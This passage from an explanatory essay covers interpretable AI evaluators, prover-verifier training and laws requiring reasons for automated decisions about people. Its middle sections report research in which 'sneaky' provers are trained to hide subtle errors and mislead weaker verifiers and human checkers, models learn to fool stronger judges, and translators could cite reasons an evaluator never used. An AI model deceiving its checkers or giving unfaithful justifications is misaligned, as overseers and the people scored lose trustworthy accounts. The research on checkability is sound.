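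A held-out test could not have revealed the fault. The held-out patients had received the same intensive care, so deleting the asthma rule would slightly lower the model's measured accuracy. Readers still had to know enough medicine to find the rule strange, and experiments are needed to show how often people catch such faults. The researchers also found the problem in one model and worried about it in another. A developer who puts accuracy first could do the same on purpose, training a readable model to look for suspicious patterns while using an opaque one for the decisions. But removing a pattern from a neural network is much harder than setting a term to zero in a readable model.

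Readable criteria can also improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results helped her team correct the data and some false assumptions, which significantly improved the predictions.

Experts who read a model often want to change it, and a large Rashomon set gives them alternatives. In the FICO data, scrambling an outside agency's risk estimate raised one model's loss by 18% but an equally accurate model's loss by only 1%. A lender who distrusts that estimate could choose the second model. Heile and colleagues' program PRAXIS lists almost all the near-best decision trees for a dataset, so users can search for one that avoids a particular feature or treats two groups more equally. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) extends the search to several kinds of model at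 once. However, *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that each additional model an organisation discloses helps an attacker reconstruct the training data.

### From tables to free text

The main objection to applying this evidence to AI evaluators is that it comes from tables with a few meaningful columns, such as age, prior offences and asthma, whereas evaluators read free text. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that even a linear model is hard to interpret if its inputs mean nothing to people, as with the individual pixels of a photograph. The numbers a language model uses to represent a letter also mean nothing to people, so a formula that combines them is hard to interpret even if it is as simple as Dawes's. Word counts are readable, but they miss most of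 what makes a letter good.

The objection is strong, but evaluators do not fall neatly on the language side of Rudin's division. People disagree about which of two letters is better, so preference data are noisy, and noise favours simple models. However, evaluators lack the predefined features that columns provide in tabular data.

A language model can supply them by answering written questions about each text. For a condolence letter, the questions might be whether it names the person who died, whether it recalls a specific memory, and whether it dwells on the writer's own troubles. Each answer becomes a 1 or a 0, and a short formula does the rest:

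| Question | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the person who died | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recalls a specific memory | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dwells on the writer's own troubles | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 3 | −1 |

A developer can set the weights by hand, as in Rao and Callison-Burch's rubric software, or fit them to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model. This is Dawes's division of labour, with a language model instead of a person recording the facts.

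The formula can only use what the questions capture, so it may be less accurate than a model that receives the whole text. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) proposes measuring this kind of loss in the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. It trains the same small language model once on the original text and once on readable graphs extracted from it, and defines the drop in accuracy as the "price of interpretability".

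Readers still cannot see why the language model gives each answer, such as whether "I will always remember her kindness" counts as a specific memory, because the reasons are in its weights. If the model tends to answer yes for well-written letters, polish will raise the score even though no criterion mentions it, and the formula will not show this. Errors also add up, as they do on the COMPAS questionnaire. If the model answers each of ten questions correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of letters will have ten correct answers.

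Even so, a narrow question is easier to check than a whole verdict. Several people can answer the memory question for 200 letters, and the developer can compare their answers with the model's. If the model does badly, the developer can reword that question and keep the rest. This works best when the questions are about plain facts. The more judgment a question requires, the more the evaluation depends on criteria nobody can read. For example, a rubric whose only question is "Is this a good letter?" is easy to read but leaves the whole judgment to the model.

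## Training systems to give answers a weaker checker can verify

An answer can be easy to check even if nobody knows how its author found it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 391 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 17 and 23 do. People who hold the third position would train AI systems to give easily checked answers without changing the systems' inner criteria. A fairly simple evaluator can then check those answers.

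### A game between a prover and a verifier

The idea comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Theorists in that field describe a proof as a game between a powerful but untrustworthy prover and a trustworthy verifier that can do only limited computation. The verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question, and the prover sends it messages. A good verifier has two properties:

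- Completeness: if the right answer is yes, some prover can always convince the verifier of it.
- Soundness: if the right answer is no, no prover can convince the verifier that it is yes.

A verifier that always answers yes is complete but unsound. One that always answers no is sound but incomplete.

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks, a prover and a verifier, to play such a game. They rewarded the verifier for correct answers and the prover for getting the verifier to answer yes, even when the correct answer was no. Both networks gain from a convincing message when the correct answer is yes. But when it is no, the prover can gain only by misleading the verifier, so the verifier has to learn to rely on what it can confirm.

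In one test, the verifier had to decide whether a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign. It could examine only part of the grid, while the prover saw all of it and could suggest where to look. After training, the prover sent the position of the plus sign if there was one. Otherwise it sent the position of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier examined that patch and answered no.

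High accuracy during training doesn't show that a verifier is sound, because the verifier may have learned some quirk of one prover's messages. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and tried to fool it, first by training the prover further and then by searching directly for messages that would work. The verifier's precision, the share of its yes answers that were correct, was 100% against the retrained prover and 99% against the direct search. The same attacks always succeeded against a verifier that had trained with a purely cooperative prover.

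The outcome also depends on the order of play. Anil and colleagues analysed eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players see the problem. Only two versions guarantee a complete and sound result at equilibrium, and in both the verifier commits to its rule before the prover does and before the problem appears. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that reveal nothing, since the verifier would use any information in them. If the verifier sees the problem before it chooses a rule, it can ignore the prover and choose whichever of "always answer yes" or "always answer no" suits that problem.

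### The objectives in OpenAI's version

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI extended the game from yes-or-no questions to mathematics problems with written solutions. Most later experiments build on this work. The prover is a language model instructed either to solve the problem and explain each step (the "helpful" role) or to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer (the "sneaky" role). The verifier is a much smaller language model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct.

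Kirchner and colleagues adapted the two definitions. Completeness now means that, for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution by any prover from the same family of models. They limited soundness to one family because they wanted to know whether a verifier can trust systems of a particular size, design and training method.

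For a problem x, let h be the helpful solution and s the sneaky one. The verifier gives any solution z a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1, and c(x, z) is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier's objective is to maximise

R_V = −½ E[ℓ(v(x, h), c(x, h))] − ½ E[ℓ(v(x, s), c(x, s))]

Here E is the average over problems, and ℓ is a penalty that is zero only when the score equals the truth. With a logarithmic penalty, a verifier that gives 0.9 to a correct helpful solution incurs a penalty of 0.11. If it gives 0.6 to an incorrect sneaky solution, the penalty is 0.92. The prover's objective is to maximise

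R_P = ½ E[r(v(x, h), c(x, h))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s), 1 − c(x, s))]

The second input to the reward r is 1 if the solution fits the prover's role, meaning the helpful prover's answer is right or the sneaky prover's is wrong. Any solution that fits the role gets a higher reward than any that doesn't. Among solutions that fit, those with higher verifier scores get higher rewards.

Theorem 1 in the paper states that, under these objectives, completeness and soundness hold if and only if the players reach a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier committing first. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first, anticipating the other's best response, and neither can gain by changing its strategy. If the verifier gave a positive score to some incorrect solution, for example, the sneaky prover could increase its reward by switching to that solution, so the players would not be at equilibrium.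 Similarly, a helpful prover that got a problem wrong could increase its reward by giving a correct solution.

The proof assumes that the prover can be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem. Such a prover could solve every problem and find every weakness in the verifier. Real language models can't, and their outputs are partly random. No theorem guarantees that training will reach the equilibrium, either. Theorem 1 therefore supports the choice of rewards, but it doesn't show that any trained verifier is sound.

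### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school word problems with known answers, including 100,000 that they generated with ChatGPT. They trained the prover on one half of the problems and the verifier on the other. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the prover's initial training used about 1,000 times as much computation as the verifier's.

Each round starts by training the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, with the same Bradley–Terry loss used for reward models. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, so the training data include the tricks that fooled earlier verifiers.

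Next, the developers train the prover by reinforcement learning, assigning it one of the two roles at random. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, and the training program subtracts the average verifier score from each solution's score. Suppose four sneaky solutions score 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.5, so the adjusted scores are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If the first solution has a wrong answer, as the sneaky role requires, its reward is 1.5. If the second has the right answer, its reward is −0.5. The other two each get −1, whether their answers are right or wrong, because they scored below average.

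That last rule departs from the theory, in which a solution that fits the role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theory, but the results were worse. The helpful and sneaky solutions remained easy to tell apart by style, and the researchers suspect the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the errors.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, compares two wrong answers a sneaky prover gave to the same problem. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the prover correctly found that Shawna is 9, but gave 5 × 9 as 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. All the arithmetic in the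 round 3 solution is correct, so a checker has to compare it with the question to find the mistake.

Verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with new provers trained only in the sneaky role. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computation remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4. When the verifier had a hundredth, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps, though different or longer attacks might have.

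The method failed when the verifier was much smaller or larger. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and produced weak provers that wrote rambling solutions. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions became accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all, while a prover of similar size to the verifier can more easily predict its mistakes. They add that poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

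### The test with human checkers

The main experiment tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 people and gave them 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. Half the solutions were correct, so a checker who accepted every one would have been right half the time. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four checkers who did no better than chance.

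For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several different ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's summary, people took longer to judge these solutions and made nearly twice as many errors as they did with less optimised ones. The decline was greatest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

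*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes training two models, one rewarded only for correct answers to questions and the other only for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure".

Kirchner and colleagues' method, checkability training, avoided this decline. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged them as well as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written solutions, and the helpful prover solved many more problems. But the checkers had very little time, so the study doesn't show how much legibility would matter to someone with ten minutes to work through a solution on paper.

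The incorrect solutions in this study were the helpful prover's own mistakes. Only a smaller pilot study tested whether people could detect deliberately misleading solutions, and Kirchner and colleagues call it "potentially flawed". Ten checkers had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round. The sneaky prover may have become better at fooling people, but fatigue may also have lowered the checkers' accuracy, and practice would have raised it.

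If the fall was real, it supports using a small model as a stand-in for people, since what fooled the model also fooled them. But it also means that training made the system increasingly good at misleading people. Soundness requires checkers to resist misleading solutions, and the experiment provides no good evidence that people did.

The pilot also included provers that had no assigned roles and were rewarded only for high verifier scores, which is close to how developers normally use a reward model. People did not become significantly better at judging these provers' solutions over the rounds.

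### The legibility tax

According to OpenAI's summary, checkability training achieved half the performance gain of training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% with checkability training and 80% with correctness training. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They borrow the idea from Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, who defines a performance tax as the performance lost to alignment relative to an unaligned baseline.

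A tax of 20 points can cancel the benefit of easier checking. Suppose checkers misjudge 10% of legible solutions and 20% of the others, in line with OpenAI's report of nearly twice as many errors, and are equally likely to misjudge right and wrong answers. For 100 problems:

| | Trained for correctness | Trained for checkability |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 40 |
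| Right answers that checkers accept | 64 | 54 |
| Wrong answers that checkers accept | 4 | 4 |

Human checkers accept the same number of wrong answers from both systems, because the legible system makes twice as many mistakes but the checkers miss half as large a share of them. They accept fewer right answers from the legible system, so a user who only wants to filter out mistakes would do better with the less legible one. Legibility would be worth more if a system might be trying to mislead its users, but the human study did not properly test that case.

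Making answers legible may reduce accuracy less than this experiment suggests. Kirchner and colleagues point out that the prover had to use the same text to work out its answer and to explain it, which may have limited its accuracy. The helpful and sneaky roles also shared one set of weights, and this may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell toward the end of each round. The researchers suggest having one model solve the problem and another turn its working into a readable solution.

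### Separating the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee tested that suggestion. They first train a solver only for correctness, then freeze its weights. Another model, the translator, rewrites the solver's working so that it is easier to check. In the faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's final answer. In the sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and has to argue for a different one. The verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones, as before.

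Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. In Kirchner and colleagues' version, a prover that gets any problem wrong is incomplete, no matter how easy its solutions are to check. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the solution when its answer is correct. They prove that their game reaches equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound.

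The solver was Llama-2-7b-chat, a small language model from 2023, and the verifier was even smaller. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the trained solver answered 57.0% correctly, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. Kim and Lee's own version of the older method got 22.3%. They conclude that their method has no legibility tax.

The first two figures are close almost by design, because the translator receives the solver's final answer with instructions to end on it. It did so 99.8% of the time. The result shows that translation need not reduce accuracy. The method also has to make solutions easier to check, but Kim and Lee did not test that with people. They report only that the translations became shorter and more structured.

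The 22.3% figure is not a good measure of the older method either. Kim and Lee used different models and a different loss, and they stopped after the sneaky prover failed to catch up in round 4. They also acknowledge that their prover did not reason separately before writing its proof, which may have lowered its accuracy. The gap of about 35 points is not a better estimate of the legibility tax than the original 20.

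One of their examples shows why shorter solutions may not be easier to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126, added 42 and answered 168. After eight rounds, the faithful and sneaky translations both gave the 42 and the 126 but left out the addition. The faithful translation gave the answer as 168, and the sneaky one gave it as 126. A checker can tell which is right only by working out the missing step.

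The reward also gives the translator little incentive to expose the solver's mistakes. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation with an above-average verifier score loses points in proportion to that score. But a translation with a below-average score loses a fixed two points, more than any above-average translation loses in the groups of four that Kim and Lee used. The translator therefore loses the least by making the wrong answer slightly more convincing than average.

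### Whether clearer writing exposes errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested rewriting more directly, although they used instructions instead of training against a verifier. They wanted to know whether a justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. They sorted answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without seeing the justification. Their measure is the average of the rater's accuracy in the four groups after seeing the justification:

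v_bal = ¼ (accuracy in group 1 + … + accuracy in group 4)

A rater who accepts everything scores 100% in the two groups of right answers and 0% in the two groups of wrong ones, so v_bal is 0.5. This prevents a model from getting a high score just because most of its answers are right.

Three kinds of rewriting changed only the presentation of an answer, using numbered steps, formal language or simpler wording. On grade-school mathematics, all three lowered v_bal for all three models tested, by 0.015 to 0.080. On harder mathematics, the effects were small and mixed. A method that compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out disagreements raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083 on the two sets of problems. For factual questions, consistent improvement required another model to check each claim. Zhu and colleagues conclude that readers need new information, not just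 clearer wording, to find errors.

Language models did most of the rating. In a study with 19 students, the students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. The justifications did not noticeably help, but the difference is too small to show that they reduced accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues also found that more accurate models tended to have lower v_bal, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern when they gave weak models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often the weak models could finish the problem. Across 12 strong models, this measure had a correlation of −0.39 with accuracy, and the most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh on it. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the most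 accurate, ranked first, so accurate models can also write reasoning that weak models can use.

The measure also predicted how well a weak model could detect errors in mathematics. When Roytburg and colleagues inserted errors into the reasoning, the measure had a 0.90 correlation with the precision of the weak model's error reports. For graduate-level science questions, they found no such relationship after allowing for length, probably because the weak model didn't know the relevant facts. A checker can redo a multiplication using only the text, but needs outside knowledge to verify a chemical's boiling point. Roytburg and colleagues did not test human readers.

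They also compared the measure with the scores of three reward models and found correlations close to zero on problems that all 12 strong models had solved. Developers who train against reward models like these should not expect legible reasoning as a side effect.

### Applying the method to evaluators

Developers could use prover–verifier training on the system being evaluated, to make its answers easier to score. They could also use it on the evaluator. For example, a strong evaluator could read two condolence letters, choose the better one and justify its choice to a weaker verifier. In the sneaky role, it would argue for the worse letter.

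Both uses require knowing which answers are right. Kirchner and colleagues rely on an answer key throughout and expect their method to be less useful where right answers are hard to obtain. They hope that legibility learned on problems with answer keys will carry over to other tasks, but they did not test this. They also propose trying it on human preferences, because the method needs only a limited set of possible final answers, such as "A is better" and "B is better".

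Using people's choices as the answer key would train the verifier to treat reasonable disagreement as deception. If 60 of 100 people prefer letter A, the training data will label A as correct. A sound verifier must then reject every argument for B, including the reasons that persuaded the other 40 people. Those reasons may contain no error, whereas any argument that 17 × 23 = 401 must contain one.

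Some later work reduces the need for answer keys, mainly in fields where right answers exist. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier that looks for errors in mathematical proofs without a reference solution. The paper notes that models rewarded only for correct final answers still often write invalid proofs. The two games described above share this weakness, since they count a solution as correct if its final answer is right. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extends the game to new forms of interaction, including some with several provers, and tests it on a graph puzzle and on checking computer code.

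Even a strong judge can be fooled when no right answer is available. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model trained with rewards from a judge, learned to fool much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. A weak verifier of open-ended answers would probably be at least as easy to fool. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) criticises prover–verifier games for optimising the legibility of the reasoning instead of the truth of the conclusion. This criticism is unfair to OpenAI's experiment, which rewarded the helpful prover for correct answers, but it would apply to a version without an answer key.

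Some good verdicts may also have no checkable justification. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can't explain. An editor may similarly prefer one letter to another without being able to say why. An evaluator required to convince a weaker verifier could therefore give up accurate verdicts or defend them with reasons it did not use.

A translator could produce such reasons and still count as faithful, because Kim and Lee's definition requires only the same final answer. Suppose an evaluator picks letter B because it is longer. The translator could write that B recalls a specific memory and A doesn't. The statement may be true, a weak model can confirm it by reading the letters, and the verdict is unchanged. But the evaluator would have picked B without the memory, and it will pick the longer letter next time. An auditor who read only the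 translation would not discover the preference for length. Testing whether judges follow the criteria they state has to be done separately.

Kirchner and colleagues accept this limit. They distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check whether a solution is correct, from explainability, which describes how the model reasoned. A valid proof justifies a mathematical answer however the prover found it. But a job applicant may need to know the actual reason for a decision. If an evaluator rejects someone because of an employment gap and the translator cites a missing certificate, the applicant can spend a year earning the certificate and be rejected again for the gap.

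## What the law requires when people are scored

People who hold the fourth position think that anyone an evaluator scores has a right to the real reasons for the decision, however accurate the score. Several laws create such a right, at least in part, for decisions about people, such as refusing a loan or dismissing a teacher. These laws do not apply to the reward models used to train chatbots, so a developer can score a chatbot's condolence letters by any criteria without explaining them.

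One argument for the right to reasons is that people can use them to check decisions about themselves, which they can't do with an accuracy rate for a whole group. Suppose a lender rejects 10,000 applicants and 1% of the rejections are mistakes. The lender may accept that rate, but no rejected applicant can tell from it whether they are among the 100. An applicant who learns that the lender counted three late payments can check the record and object if the payments were somebody else's. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that writes many of the rules on consumer lending, gave this argument and two others in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023): reasons also teach people how to improve their credit, and having to give them makes it harder for lenders to discriminate unnoticed.

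Defenders of the right to an explanation can accept that it may reduce accuracy if lenders avoid models whose decisions they can't explain. Courts hold trials even where a statistical model could predict most verdicts, because defendants are entitled to answer the case against them and also have an interest in the correct result.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids US lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age. It also entitles people to a statement of reasons when a lender turns them down. Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either give the reasons or explain how to get them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't simply cite its internal standards or tell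 applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, although the CFPB thinks that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. If a computer scores an application and a loan officer then reviews it, the reasons must come from whichever stage the applicant failed.

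Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. But the lender must name the real factor even if its connection with repaying a loan is obscure. The CFPB gives "age of automobile" as an example.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose any credit score they used in refusing credit, usually with up to four factors that lowered it. This list does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because the factors that lowered the score may differ from the lender's reasons for refusing credit.

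### Finding the reasons in a scorecard

Regulation B dates from a time when many lenders used scorecards, which give points for each fact about an applicant and add them up. Suppose a lender has a pass mark of 100, and an applicant gets 70:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for applicants who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | 20 | 28 | 38 |
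| Share of credit limits in use | 12 | 24 | 27 |
| Age of automobile | 5 | 16 | 17 |
| Time in current job | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| Total | 70 | 101 | 118 |

The CFPB describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. In the first, the lender compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the largest shortfalls are 12 points for the share of credit limits in use, 11 for the car and 8 for late payments. In the second, the lender compares the applicant with everyone who applied, and the largest shortfalls are 18 points for late payments, 15 for the share of credit limits in use and 12 for the car.

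A lender that listed three reasons would give the same three under both methods. If it listed only two, the first method would leave out late payments and the second would leave out the car. The regulation doesn't say how many reasons to list, but it would be hard to deny that a shortfall of 8 or 12 points was a principal reason when the applicant missed the pass mark by 30, so this lender should list all three. Even with a scorecard, the reasons depend partly on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

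### Why an opaque model makes this harder

Both methods rely on each factor having its own points. The applicant's total is 31 points below the average for people who just passed, and that gap divides exactly among the five factors (12 + 11 + 8 + 2 − 2). In a neural network or a random forest, the effect of one factor can depend on all the others, so there may be more than one way to divide the gap.

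Suppose a model deducts 30 points from applicants who are using most of their credit and have also changed jobs recently, but deducts nothing for either fact alone. An applicant with both loses 30 points and fails. To find the reason, the lender could start from a typical applicant and change one fact at a time. If it changes credit use first, the score stays the same, then falls by 30 when it changes the job, so the job appears to be the whole reason. In the opposite order, credit use appears to be the whole reason. The lender could average the two orders and assign 15 points to each fact.

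All three accounts add up to the right total, but they would produce different notices. The CFPB also accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes, but this model doesn't assign points to each factor, so there is nothing to compare. A real model may have hundreds of inputs that overlap in this way. Lenders that use such a model generally need a separate explanation method, of the kind that Rudin criticises for misdescribing the model, and misdescribing the principal reason breaches Regulation B.

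Some lenders use information that doesn't appear in an application or a credit file, such as where a person shops. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB warned lenders not to pick the nearest item on its sample form when the real reason isn't listed there. If a model rejects someone because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believes the profession matters because of what it pays. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of the shops they used, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would need to give details such as the type of shop or the goods.

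### What the withdrawn circulars changed

The CFPB had addressed opaque models directly in the earlier Circular 2022-03, telling lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In May 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency said it now issues guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance. It also called the withdrawals "not necessarily final", but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the CFPB restated the duty in May 2026 in a "Circular 2026-03". That number may be a mistake for 2022-03, which covered the same subject.

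The withdrawals did not change the duty. The circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements of their own, and the Act, Regulation B and the official interpretation do not depend on them. Lenders have lost worked examples of what counts as specific. They probably also face less risk of federal enforcement, since the CFPB announced in the same notice that it was cutting back, but applicants can still sue under the Act.

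Changes to Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026 also left the duty to give reasons in place. According to the CFPB's *Regulations and policy*, the agency removed the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, and narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the changes, lists notices of reasons among the parts left untouched. Opponents have challenged the changes in at least two lawsuits. Rouzer (2026) announced the later one in October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

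Reasons may nevertheless have become less useful to people who suspect discrimination. Suppose applicants learn from their notices that a lender counts the age of their cars, and this mostly harms one racial group. They could once have argued that the effect was unlawful unless the lender had a legitimate business need that it could not meet as well in a less harmful way. Under the new rule, they would have to show that the lender designed or applied the factor intending to treat the group differently. Other laws, including the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and some state laws, still allow claims based on effects.

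### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to see the data that organisations hold about them. If an organisation makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A company that only supplies scores may also have to provide this information. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

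In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer a poor credit risk. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that rating, and the dispute went through the Austrian data protection authority and courts before a Vienna court referred it to the Court of Justice.

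The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its purpose is to let the customer contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this standard. The company must provide the explanation even if its system is complex.

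The Court suggested it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. On the scorecard above, if having no late payments would have earned an applicant 50 points instead of 20, the lender could say, "With no late payments in the past two years, you would have passed." Lenders can test such statements even on an opaque model. The Court left national courts to decide whether a particular explanation is good enough, so one such statement might not always suffice.

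Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company that raises this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. A country can't adopt a general rule that trade secrets always take priority.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III classes many of the ways AI is used to evaluate people as high-risk, including grading students, screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover topics such as accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, features that help explain the output. Article 14 requires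 these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly and override it, and they must guard against trusting it too much.

None of that information has to reach the person being scored, but Article 86 lets some people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of most Annex III systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 15(1)(h), it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it can help an applicant whom a recruiter rejected after looking at an AI ranking. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such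 a right.

The main duties for Annex III systems, including those in Articles 13 and 14, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027. It is less clear how the delay affects Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act but covers only systems classed as high-risk.

### Colorado's replacement for its AI Act

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new law drops several of the most controversial requirements, including impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care. Most of the remaining requirements concern disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the new law (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). But in late November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as the starting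 date (*A view from DC*, 2026).

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe, in plain language, the decision and the system's part in it. It must also explain how to request more information, including the system's name and developer and the types and sources of personal data it used. The person can ask to correct wrong data, but not a score or prediction, and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have access to enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output, but not to its code or weights.

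These provisions do not expressly require the organisation to give the person a reason. An employer might comply by writing, "We rejected your application. An automated system ranked all the applicants, and our recruiter interviewed the top 20." The applicant would learn how much the system affected the decision but not what criteria it used.

The legislature left the details to the state's attorney general, whose August draft went much further. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required organisations to state the principal reasons specifically. If a reason was an inference, the organisation would have had to identify the inference and the data behind it, as when an employer infers an applicant's social class from their address and past jobs. If a reason was a score, the person would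 have been entitled to see it. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord who charges a double deposit has to tell the tenant that a system put their risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100, based on rental history and credit score.

The law firm Fisher Phillips concluded that under the proposed rules, employers who could not explain how a tool had materially influenced a decision would be breaking the law. But the draft did not require much detail about how each factor counted. Under its terms, "credit score and length of employment" was specific enough.

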